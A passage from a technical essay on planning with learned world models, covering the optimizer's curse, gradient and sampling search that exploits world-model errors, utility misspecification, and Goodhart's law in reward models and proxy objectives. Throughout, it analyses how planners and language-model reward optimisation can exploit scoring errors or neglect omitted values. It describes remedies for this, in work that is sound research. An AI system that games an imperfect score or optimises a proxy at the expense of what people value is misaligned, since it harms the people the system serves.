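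Ordinary latent distance is the special case at the highest noise level. The noisy goal then carries no information, so the network's best output is the average future, and the error is the squared distance between that average and the goal.

Lower noise levels matter when a plan has several possible outcomes. Suppose the goal is at 2 on a line. Plan A ends at −2 or 2 with equal probability, and plan B always ends at 1. Latent distance uses plan A's average outcome, 0, whose squared distance from the goal is 4. Plan B's is 1, so plan B scores better. But if a little noise moves the goal to 1.9, the network, given plan A, restores it to about 2, with almost no error. Given plan B, it returns 1, so plan A scores better. Plan A is the right choice if only reaching the goal counts, because plan B never reaches it. If being close also counts, plan B may be better, since its expected squared distance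 from the goal is 1 and plan A's is 8. The likelihood score therefore builds in a utility that rewards reaching the goal and ignores near misses.

With very little noise, the network can restore the goal without using the actions, so the score doesn't measure how good the plan is. Hu and colleagues therefore train mostly at high noise levels and score plans at intermediate to high ones. S-JEPA also predicts the end state of a short plan without a step-by-step rollout.

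One test of the score used a wall with two door slots. Only one slot was open in each episode, and the planner could not see which. S-JEPA reached the goal in 86% of cases, compared with 42% for the same network when its plans were scored by latent distance, and 38% for DINO-WM. The advantage over latent distance disappeared when the same slot was always open. On the three standard DINO-WM tasks, where outcomes are predictable, S-JEPA matched or slightly trailed DINO-WM's success rate but planned between 4 and 16 times faster.

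On CALVIN, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, S-JEPA achieved 57% and latent distance 31% when both planners received goal pictures. Part of this gain comes from S-JEPA's network rather than its score. In a version trained on shorter futures, a conventional predictor with latent distance achieved 27%, S-JEPA's network with latent distance 32%, and the full method 46%. The paper's headline comparison on CALVIN is 63% against 31%, but in that test S-JEPA received a written instruction and the other planner received a goal picture. On a real arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials from goal pictures, compared with 60 for a conventional predictor with latent distance.

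The new score still works only over a limited range. Hu and colleagues replaced the first action of a recorded plan with alternatives and measured the share that scored better than the original. For a network trained on futures up to half a second ahead, the share was 0.4% when the goal was half a second away but 53% when it was two seconds away, no better than chance. Training on futures up to two seconds ahead reduced the 53% to 1.7%. Goals as distant as those in Singh's TwoRoom tests would need training on futures about that far ahead, or subgoals along the way.

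## Why searching harder can give worse plans

Every score contains some error, whether from the world model or from a misleading measure of distance. The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that looks better than it is because of such an error. A planner that also adjusts its plans to improve their scores doesn't have to find these plans by chance, because it can move towards them step by step.

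### The winner's score is too high

Suppose $N$ plans are equally good, and each plan's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner is then just the plan with the luckiest error. Its *optimism*, the amount by which its predicted result beats its real one, averages about $1.5\sigma$ for $N = 10$, $2.5\sigma$ for $N = 100$ and $3.2\sigma$ for $N = 1{,}000$. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that reproduces these values:

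$$\text{average optimism} \approx \sigma\,(0.2069\,\ln\ln N + 0.942)^4$$

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. It doesn't require equal plans or normal errors, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows. Let $V$ be a plan's score and $\mu$ its true value, and compare the chosen plan $i$ with the truly best plan $b$:

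$$V_i - \mu_i \;\ge\; V_i - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $i$, and the second because $i$ has the higher score. If each plan's score is right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the chosen plan's optimism averages at least zero.

The effect shrinks when the plans clearly differ. With three plans whose true values are one $\sigma$ apart, the average optimism is $0.54\sigma$ and the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time. At three $\sigma$ apart, the figures are $0.07\sigma$ and 98%. (The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.) The effect also shrinks when the plans share their errors. If a world model makes every plan look better by the same amount, all the scores are too high, but the error doesn't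 change their ranking.

The curse as described so far inflates the planner's estimate of its chosen plan but doesn't make the choice worse. If all scores are equally reliable, the highest-scoring plan still has the highest expected true value, and comparing more plans still helps. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of 10 plans has a score of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1, while the best-scoring of 1,000 has a score of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. The larger search roughly doubles both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen plan.

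Considering more options can lead to a worse choice when some scores are less reliable than others. A comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. The first box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by a random amount, the difference between two 20-sided dice. The highest of these nine labels reads 60. Someone who looked at all ten boxes and took the one with the highest label would get 45 coins, five fewer than someone who had seen only the first box.

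### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with a *prior*, an estimate made before seeing the score. If true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and everything is normally distributed, the corrected score is

$$\hat\mu = w\,V + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The less reliable a score is, the further the formula pulls it towards the mean. Choosing the plan with the highest corrected score removes the curse, provided the prior and the error sizes are right. When $\sigma$ is the same for every plan, the correction lowers the top plan's score but leaves the ranking unchanged.

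For the boxes, the dice noise has a standard deviation of about 8.2. With a prior mean of 45 and $\tau = 5$, the label of 60 shrinks to 49.1, so the exact 50 wins. With $\tau = 6$, it shrinks only to 50.3, and the noisy box wins again. The decision therefore depends on $\tau$, which the person choosing may have no good way to estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former charity analyst, raises this objection about comparing charities and describes any particular prior as very hard to defend, though one reply is that it is equally hard to attack.

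In a learned planner, a neural network that misjudges a plan will usually misjudge it the same way every time, so scoring the plan repeatedly doesn't measure $\sigma$. The network's errors are also likely to be largest for plans unlike anything in the recordings, where there is no data to measure them. The simple correction assumes that a plan's error is unrelated to how the search found the plan, which is false once the search starts adjusting plans to raise their scores.

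### Search that moves towards the errors

Write the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus its optimism, $C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu and colleagues split the direction in which a gradient search changes the actions into two parts:

$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}}(a) = \underbrace{-\nabla_a C_{\text{true}}(a)}_{\text{real improvement}} + \underbrace{\nabla_a \epsilon(a)}_{\text{growth in optimism}}$$

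The search has no way to separate the two parts, and the second can dominate even when the errors are tiny. A model that compares plans well can therefore still be useless for improving them. Suppose the plan is a single number $a$, the true cost is $(a-2)^2$ and the optimism is $0.1\sin(100a)$. The model correctly ranks $a = 1$ (true cost 1) above $a = 0$ (true cost 4), because errors of at most 0.1 can't close a gap of 3. But at $a = 1$ the slope of the true cost is only −2, while the slope of the error near there varies between −10 and 10.

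Adjusting a plan can also inflate its score far more than sampling does. Suppose a plan consists of 50 numbers, each of which adds an error of +0.1 or −0.1 to the score depending on its exact value. The total error of a random plan has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good random plans is overrated by about 2.3. A search that adjusts each number separately can make all 50 errors positive, which overrates the plan by 5. Random sampling would find such a plan about once in $2^{50}$ (roughly a million billion) tries.

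CEM uses no gradients, but each round samples around the highest-scoring plans from the previous one, so it drifts in the same way. This happened in the high-level search in *Mind the Gap*, which found macro-actions with excellent predicted results but poor subgoals.

### Ninety search steps in AntMaze

Liu and colleagues measured real improvement and optimism separately, using a frozen three-level H-JEPA model in AntMaze, the task with the four-legged robot. H-JEPA's own planner starts from random candidates and improves them with up to 90 gradient steps. At 720 replanning points, the team predicted where the next 10 actions (5 at the shortest horizon) would lead, then executed those actions from the same simulator state. The error is the squared latent distance between the end state and the current subgoal.

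The executed error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 search steps, then stalled, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so optimism, the gap between the two, rose from 8.6 to 16.7. Over the whole search, the predicted error improved by about 10 and the executed error by about 2, so roughly four fifths of the predicted improvement did not appear in execution. The planner optimises over a longer horizon than these 10 actions, which might help explain why the executed error stalled, but not why the gap kept growing.

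The team then tested how well the same model ranks plans from different sources. At each of 300 saved states, they took eight plans from each source, executed them all, and compared the actual ranking with the predicted one. The recorded plans came from moments in the training data when the robot was in a similar state. The proposals came from CriticJEPA's trained network, which is also given the goal.

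| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best plan | Executed error of its pick | Average optimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Trained proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight 12.5% of the time, so the model ranks its own search results no better than chance. This may be partly because all eight are top results of the same search, and plans that are nearly equal are hard to rank even with an accurate model. The difference in optimism is harder to explain this way. Ranking well also isn't enough to produce a good plan, since the recorded plans weren't chosen with the goal in mind and the best of them is often poor.

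### The same search, run again

The planner's random starting points also strongly affect which tasks it solves. Liu and colleagues ran H-JEPA three times on the same 50 AntMaze tasks, with the same model and starting states. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, but together they solved 46 of the 50, or 92%. Twenty-two tasks succeeded in all three runs, and another 24 succeeded in only one or two.

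If every task were equally hard and each run's result were pure luck, three runs with these success rates would together solve about 49 tasks, with 18 or 19 of them solved in all three runs. The real figures are not far from that, so most failures here come from the search and not from tasks that the model can't handle. But a robot can't reach the 92% by running the search three times and keeping the best plan, because it has no score that can rank the results.

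Three further runs with five times as many candidates at the lowest level did no better, averaging 70%. Changing the random start of only the top-level search flipped the outcome of 44% of tasks, and changing only the bottom level's flipped 38%. For the tasks whose outcome varied, the team also decoded maze positions from the top-level subgoals. In failed runs, 2.3% of these subgoals were inside a wall, compared with 0.9% in successful runs. These shares are small, but each run involves many subgoals.

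### Starting from plans that resemble the data

One remedy is to search only among plans the model is likely to evaluate accurately. CriticJEPA does this with a proposal network trained on recordings of a robot. Training treats the state the robot reached in each stretch of recording as the goal, and the network learns to turn random noise into the actions that led there. Different noise gives different plans for the world model to compare.

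| Planner | Success, standard tasks | Success, new tasks | Trillion operations per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| Best of 100–200 proposals per level | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.6 |
| Best of 25–100 per level, after 5 gradient steps each | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.1 |

These are averages over three separately trained world models. Comparing proposals beat gradient search with about one eightieth of the computation, and adding a few gradient steps improved the results further. The drawbacks are that each level of each world model needs an extra trained network, and that the proposals stay close to what the recordings contain. The gains on Push-T were smaller, from 43.3% to 57.3% with two levels.

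On the two-level version of Cube, a single proposal solved every task, as did the best of 100. Adding five gradient steps lowered success to 92.0%. The setup with gradient steps also used fewer candidates, but the gradient steps are the more likely cause of the drop because one proposal was enough without them.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains the proposals and the world model together, so both shape the latent space. Its average success rate across ten simulated tasks was 93.5%, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with CEM, and it planned 32 times faster on the four tasks where speed was measured. The encoder and training also differ, so the improvement can't all be credited to the proposals.

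A less demanding version needs no proposal network. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a planner to help an existing robot policy when it stops making progress. They measure which actions tend to vary together in recordings and draw CEM's samples only along those directions, centred on the policy's choice. Over 3,000 simulated trials, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. In a comparison on four of the ten tasks, using samples that were only smooth over time, as in iCEM, lowered the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. On a real robot, a planning cycle took 108 milliseconds.

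The planner turned 369 failures into successes but also 102 successes into failures. On one task, the world model predicted that the robot would grasp a thin wine bottle, but the robot sometimes knocked it over, and the success rate fell by a point. Crosby and colleagues state that their sampling reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of model errors.

### Penalties for straying

A planner can also refine its plans but charge them for moving away from where they started. CriticJEPA does this during its gradient steps by minimising

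$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the original proposal, $d$ is the number of action values and $\lambda = 0.1$. The final choice among the refined plans uses the predicted cost alone. The penalty adds almost no computation of its own, although each gradient step needs another rollout. On one AntMaze model, two steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%. Ten steps gave 91.3% and twenty gave 90.7%, a decline small enough to be chance in 150 episodes. Because $\lambda$ stayed fixed, it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the penalty and how much from stopping early.

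Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TD-M(PC)²* that keeping a planner's search close to known behaviour harms exploration, so a system that is still learning gathers less useful data.

Another kind of penalty uses several world models, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree on inputs similar to the training data and differ on other inputs, so the planner can add their disagreement to the cost. Suppose three models give plan A costs of 4, 5 and 6, and plan B costs of 0, 3 and 9. Plan B has the lower average, 4 against 5. Adding one standard deviation gives 5.8 for A and 7.7 for B, so the planner chooses A. With this penalty, the search gains little by exploiting one model's errors unless the other models share them.

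Penalising disagreement between several models multiplies the compute needed for training and for every rollout by the number of models. It can't detect an error that all the models make, which is a real risk when they learn from the same recordings. It may also reject a good plan because the plan is new. Crosby and colleagues use five value networks but average them instead of penalising disagreement. Replacing the five with one lowered success by 8.3 points, so even averaging seems to remove a good deal of error.

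### Training the model for the search it will face

The remedies so far restrict the search, but another option is to correct the model errors that the search would find. The most direct way is to execute the plans that the search ranks highest, record what happens, and train the model on the results. This takes time on the real system or a simulator, and it has to be repeated for several rounds because the retrained model has new errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* presents a related method, which trains the world model to withstand adversarial inputs (small changes chosen to mislead it).

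Training on data from the planner can leave errors in the value function uncorrected. Lin and colleagues found this in TD-MPC2, a widely used planner with a terminal value function. The function estimates how well a simpler learned policy would do after the horizon, but the planner gathers the data. If the policy would go somewhere the planner avoids, there are no data to correct the function's estimate for that place. The function overestimated values by about 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controllable joints. Their fix keeps the policy close to the actions in the data without constraining the planner. It takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation, and it improved performance by large margins, particularly on the humanoid tasks.

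Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, correct some of these errors using only existing recordings. They found that when they slightly changed a recorded action, the model's prediction often moved closer to the recorded outcome. But when they ran the changed action in the simulator, the result was farther from that outcome. A planner with that outcome as its goal would therefore rank the wrong action higher.

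During training, their method takes one gradient step from each recorded action to find such an alternative. It compares the prediction error for the real action, $E(a)$, with the error for the alternative, $E(\hat a)$, and adds a penalty for each batch of examples:

$$\max\left(0,\ \text{average of } E(a) - E(\hat a)\right)$$

The penalty is zero if the real actions explain their outcomes at least as well, on average, as the alternatives do. Training needs an extra gradient calculation for each example, but planning needs no extra computation. The method raised success in all twelve comparisons, which tested two kinds of world model in six settings. Most gains were between 2 and 6 points, although one model's success on a strict version of TwoRoom rose from 82.0% to 95.8%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so some of the smaller gains may disappear if the models are retrained.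 Wang and colleagues also used the alternatives to choose which actions to try in the simulator when collecting new training data, which led to better planning than trying random nearby actions.

### Optimising the states as well as the actions

A long rollout is hard to search by gradient because the effect of an early action passes through every later prediction. GRASP, the planner in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, avoids this by treating the intermediate states as unknowns too. It starts with a noisy straight line of states from start to goal, and adjusts states and actions together so that each state follows from the one before:

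$$\min_{s,\,a}\ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert F(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\rVert^2, \qquad s_0 \text{ and } s_H = \text{goal fixed}$$

Here $F$ is the world model. All $H$ predictions can run at the same time because none depends on another. However, the search can now exploit the model's errors through the states as well as the actions. The researchers found that a tiny change to some states far from the goal made the model predict reaching the goal in one step.

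GRASP therefore ignores the gradient with respect to each prediction's input state and uses only the gradient for the action. It also favors predictions near the goal at every step, adds random noise to the states to escape dead ends, and periodically runs ordinary gradient search on the full rollout. Without the full-rollout search, success on 40-step Push-T plans fell from 59.0% to 1.6%, because nothing else forces each state to match the prediction from the previous one exactly. Restoring the state gradients instead lowered success from 59.0% to 46.6%.

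| Plan length on Push-T | CEM | Ordinary gradient search | GRASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 steps | 61.4% (35 s) | 51.0% (18 s) | 59.0% (9 s) |
| 50 steps | 30.2% (96 s) | 37.6% (76 s) | 43.4% (15 s) |
| 60 steps | 7.2% (83 s) | 16.4% (147 s) | 26.2% (49 s) |
| 80 steps | 2.8% (132 s) | 6.4% (161 s) | 10.4% (59 s) |

The times are medians for successful plans, and the paper states that the success rates are measured under the learned world model. The results therefore show that GRASP is faster than its rivals at finding plans that succeed in the model, including any that exploit the model's errors. The AntMaze experiments suggest that success in the model can differ greatly from success in the actual environment.

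### When the model is exact

A chess program's predictions contain no errors to exploit. If it could also search every line to the end of the game, the optimism $\epsilon$ would be zero for every plan and each better score would be a real improvement. Its estimates of the positions where it stops do contain errors, but deeper search usually helps even so, and chess programs have grown stronger as faster computers let them look further ahead. (An exact model doesn't protect a planner whose utility function is itself wrong.)

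Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that looking further ahead makes decisions less reliable in some game trees. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move, each player always has two moves, and the program's evaluation is wrong 10% of the time. If the program looks one move ahead, it classifies a lost position correctly only if it evaluates both resulting positions correctly, so it errs on 19% of lost positions. It errs on 9% of won positions with one winning move and 1% of those with two.

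The overall effect depends on how these cases mix. If the two resulting positions are won or lost independently, with the same share of wins at every level, the average error rises from 10% to 11.7% after one level of search and 14.1% after two. If the two positions are always both won or both lost, and wins and losses are equally common, the average error is still 10% after one level but falls to 2.8% after two. Real games have to lie between these two cases, because in the second the program's choice of move makes no difference. In chess, positions one move apart usually offer similar prospects, which is one reason deeper search helps there.

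## How much the choice of plan depends on the utility function

If the world model is exact and the search always finds the highest-scoring plan, the choice of plan depends only on the utility function. Some small changes to that function can reverse a decision, while some large ones affect no decisions.

### Changes that make no difference

Multiply every utility by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$. Each plan's score changes in the same way:

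$$\mathbb{E}[aU + b] = a\,\mathbb{E}[U] + b$$

so the ranking stays the same. If the parcel robot's utilities of 100, 80, 30 and 0 become 210, 170, 70 and 10, the scores of the ramp, corridor and lift go from 70, 75 and 60 to 150, 160 and 130, and the corridor still wins. Utility has no natural zero or unit, much like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 shows that any preferences between gambles that satisfy a few consistency conditions amount to maximising expected utility. The utility function is unique, except that it can be multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a rational agent need not satisfy these conditions, and that people hold some values they can't trade off on a single scale. A developer who gives every end state one number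 has to make those trade-offs anyway.

The utility function's scale matters when the score includes another term. CriticJEPA, for example, adds a penalty for changing the proposed actions, and doubling the predicted cost would halve the penalty's relative weight.

The relative gaps between utilities also matter. If the parcel robot's designer values a late delivery at 74 instead of 80, the corridor's score drops to 69.6 and the robot chooses the ramp. Few people could say confidently whether 74 or 80 is right.

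### Curvature and attitude to risk

Suppose one plan earns 50 for certain and another has a 60% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. If utility equals the amount earned, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 60 compared with 50. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain plan has the higher expected utility, 7.07 compared with 6, and the gamble would need a success rate above about 71% to beat it. Both functions rank any two certain amounts the same way. They differ only in how they treat risk, because the square root flattens as the amount grows. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes using this kind of diminishing return to make AI systems risk-averse, and points out that such a system still maximises expected utility.

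If a planner predicts only one end state per plan, any increasing transformation of its utility leaves its choice unchanged. DINO-WM, for example, would choose the same plan whether it minimised latent distance or its square. But the two can favour different plans when a planner averages over several predicted end states. Suppose plan A ends either at the goal or 3 units away, with equal probability, and plan B always ends 1.8 units away. Plan A has the lower average distance (1.5 against 1.8), but plan B has the lower average squared distance (3.24 against 4.5). A developer who adds sampled futures to an existing planner therefore also chooses how it treats risk, perhaps without noticing.

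### All-or-nothing goals

The simplest utility is 1 if the end state meets the goal and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of success, which is often what the user cares about. But it gives a search little guidance, because every end state that misses the goal scores 0, however close it came.

If one random plan in 10,000 succeeds, a batch of 300 contains a success 3% of the time. Otherwise every candidate scores 0, so CEM picks its elites arbitrarily and the next batch is no more likely to contain a success. Ten such rounds find a success about a quarter of the time. Gradient search does no better, since the utility function's slope is zero almost everywhere.

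Partial credit, such as a score for getting close, guides the search but changes the utility, so the planner may choose a plan that reliably comes close over a riskier one that could succeed. Another remedy is to keep the utility unchanged and draw better candidates, for example from a network trained on recordings. If one candidate in 100 succeeds, a batch of 300 contains at least one success 95% of the time.

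### When the utility is nearly right

Let $U$ be the right utility and $\hat U$ the one the planner uses, and suppose they differ by at most $\eta$ on every end state that the planner could reach. Let $\hat a$ be the plan it chooses and $a^*$ the truly best one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \hat a] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat U \mid \hat a] - \eta \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat U \mid a^*] - \eta \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a^*] - 2\eta$$

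The middle step holds because the planner ranks $\hat a$ highest, and the other two hold because the utilities differ by at most $\eta$. The regret is therefore at most $2\eta$. For example, if the utilities differ by at most 1 point on a 100-point scale, the regret is at most 2 points.

This guarantee depends on the largest error on any reachable end state, which developers rarely know because they can usually measure only the average error on ordinary states. If a utility is off by 0.01 almost everywhere and by 1 on one end state in a million, its average error is still about 0.01, but the bound on regret is 2. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The system normally produces the worst output only 2% of the time. The score, which is 60% true value and 40% a spurious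 component, ranks the other two outputs correctly, so it looks informative in normal use. But it ranks the worst output highest, so maximising it loses 0.5 in true value. The bound implies that the score is off by at least 0.25 somewhere, yet a test on 50 ordinary outputs would miss the worst one 36% of the time.

The set of reachable end states also depends on the planner. A longer horizon, new actions or a better search can bring in states where $\hat U$ is badly wrong, so upgrading the planner can make a previously safe utility unsafe. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm, and conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on how hard they optimise.

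Another weakness of regret as a measure of safety is that it compares the chosen plan only with the best one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points, the value if nobody deploys the AI system and the value of a world whose state is unrelated to what people want. Suppose the best plan is worth 100, not deploying the system is worth 60, and an unrelated world is worth 0. A plan with a regret of 30 then leaves people better off than they would be without the system. A regret of 45 leaves them slightly worse off, and a regret of 95 means they lose over 90% of the value they would have had without it.

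### Tiny chances of huge outcomes

An outcome with a probability of one in a million and a utility of 100 million adds 100 to a plan's expected utility, which is more than the parcel robot's best plan scored in total (75). If the outcome's true probability is zero, the planner chooses the plan because of something that will not happen.

Testing can hardly detect such an error. To be 95% sure that the outcome's probability is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials in which it never occurs. The earlier bounds on prediction error assumed a utility between 0 and 1, and they grow in proportion to the utility's range. With a range of 100 million, a total variation error of one in a million can shift a score by 100.

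One reply is to *bound the utility*. With a cap of 1,000, the same outcome adds only 0.001. However, the planner then treats everything beyond the cap as equal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses if its developers clipped its reward. If the lower limit is a loss of a million, the planner rates a plan that risks losing ten million no worse than one that risks losing a million.

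Another reply is to *ignore tiny probabilities*, say those below one in 100,000. The choice of plan then depends on how the developer divides up the outcomes. A plan with 1,000 different ways to fail, each with a probability of one in a million, has a total risk of one in 1,000, but the rule ignores all of it if the model lists the failures separately. Small risks also add up when the system makes millions of decisions.

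Planners that estimate expected utility from a few sampled futures unintentionally ignore most very unlikely outcomes. With eight samples per plan, a one-in-a-million outcome will appear for about one plan in 125,000. When it does, that plan's estimated utility rises to at least 12.5 million, higher than that of any other candidate.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that maximises a proxy utility covering only some of the things people care about. In the model, the world has $L$ attributes and people want more of each, but the proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of them. Resources are limited, and once they are fully used, more of one attribute requires less of another.

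One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards these two, the proxy keeps rising, but true utility rises only until every attribute is 5, for a total of 20. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are 0.

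They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. They also identify when true utility can fall without limit. Roughly, this happens when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough. For instance, suppose true utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $e^x + e^y \le 2$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Lowering $y$ from −5 to −10 allows $x$ to rise by only 0.003, but a maximiser makes that trade and keeps making similar ones as long as $y$ can fall.

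The result assumes a fixed proxy, complete optimisation and an omitted attribute that competes for resources. But if the system can keep all omitted attributes constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in true utility. This is hard in practice because the designer may not know what the omitted attributes are. Alternatively, people can regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. If the system also changes the world slowly and wastes no resources, each round improves true utility until those attributes matter equally.

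Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a utility on outcomes must contain to be safe. They assume a planner that knows its environment perfectly, and true utilities that are independent across outcomes. The number of bits is then at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-w}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable value and $w$ is slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated utility. Averaged over the possible environments, the chance that a capable planner could bring about any particular outcome is at most $p$.

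With $p$ at one in a million, $v = 0.5$ and $w = 0.01$, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they expect safe outcomes to be so rare that specifying one might take terabytes, and expect a planner to need millions or billions of such outcomes. The independence assumption matters at least as much. Under it, the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar outcomes, but people train utility functions because they expect them to generalise. Marklund and colleagues also analyse groups of outcomes with identical values and argue that the requirement stays large, but that argument relies on further assumptions about which outcomes a planner can reach. In the same model, they prove that a limited amount of optimisation can do better than a policy chosen with no information, even when the utility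 function contains very little information.

### When errors take over at the top

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A common way to formalise it is to write the planner's utility as $\hat U = U + X$, where $U$ is the true utility and $X$ is an error, and examine how $U$ changes as the planner selects for ever higher values of $\hat U$. The result depends largely on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

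Kwa and colleagues prove two results about selecting plans with increasingly high scores, assuming that the error is independent of true utility. If the error has sufficiently light tails and true utility has no upper limit, the average true utility of the selected plans grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility has much lighter tails, the average true utility returns to the average for unselected plans, because an extreme score almost always results from an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that sufficiently heavy-tailed errors can even make $U$ and $\hat U$ negatively correlated among the top scores.

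*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where true utility has an upper limit and the system picks the best-scoring of $N$ random candidates.

| Error in the score | True utility of the winner as $N$ grows |
| --- | --- |
| Normal | approaches the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | levels off above average |
| Heavy-tailed | returns to the average |
| Normal, but widest for poor candidates | can end below average |

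The last row shows why the independence assumption matters. Suppose half of all plans are good, with a true utility of 1, and half are bad, with a true utility of 0. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for good plans and 2 for bad ones. Of the plans that score above 1, 62% are good. The share falls back to 50% for plans that score above 2, and to 6% for those above 4.

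Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which the error averages zero at every level of true utility, but only ordinary plans have any error. The top scores all come from ordinary plans, so true utility stays bounded. They give its limit as 0, but in their example it is 1, the most that an ordinary plan can be worth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case where lighter tails are worse. In their example, large errors go with low true utility. When the planner accepts only plans that score above $m$, true utility falls roughly as $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ is larger for lighter tails. At $m = 10$, true utility is about 0.01 for $b = 3$ and 0.001 for $b = 4$.

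Most tests of these results use *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports the same for widely used open models, so its experiments use artificially constructed heavy-tailed rewards.

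Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average, and all six were on the same programming benchmark. With one reward model, accuracy peaked when it was used to choose between two answers and was 5.9 points lower when it was used to choose among 32. Three others did worse than a random choice at every number of answers tested, by 7.6 to 17.1 points with 32 answers. One of these was Starling-7B, from the same family as a model whose scores had looked roughly normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues. The spread of the top scores was also a poor predictor of these failures, so finding them requires checking the quality of the top-scoring answers.

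Such a check can partly answer Maier and colleagues' argument that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a limit on $N$ and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit improved accuracy by 9.2 points over always choosing among 32 answers. But they prove that a check on 32 answers guarantees nothing about larger searches.

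Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of training data. They measure optimisation by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here between the system's optimised and original behaviour. In their model, true utilities are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and people have made $M$ comparisons between pairs of options. If every option is relevant to the task, a KL budget of $K$ can raise average true utility by at most

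$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2M)\}}$$

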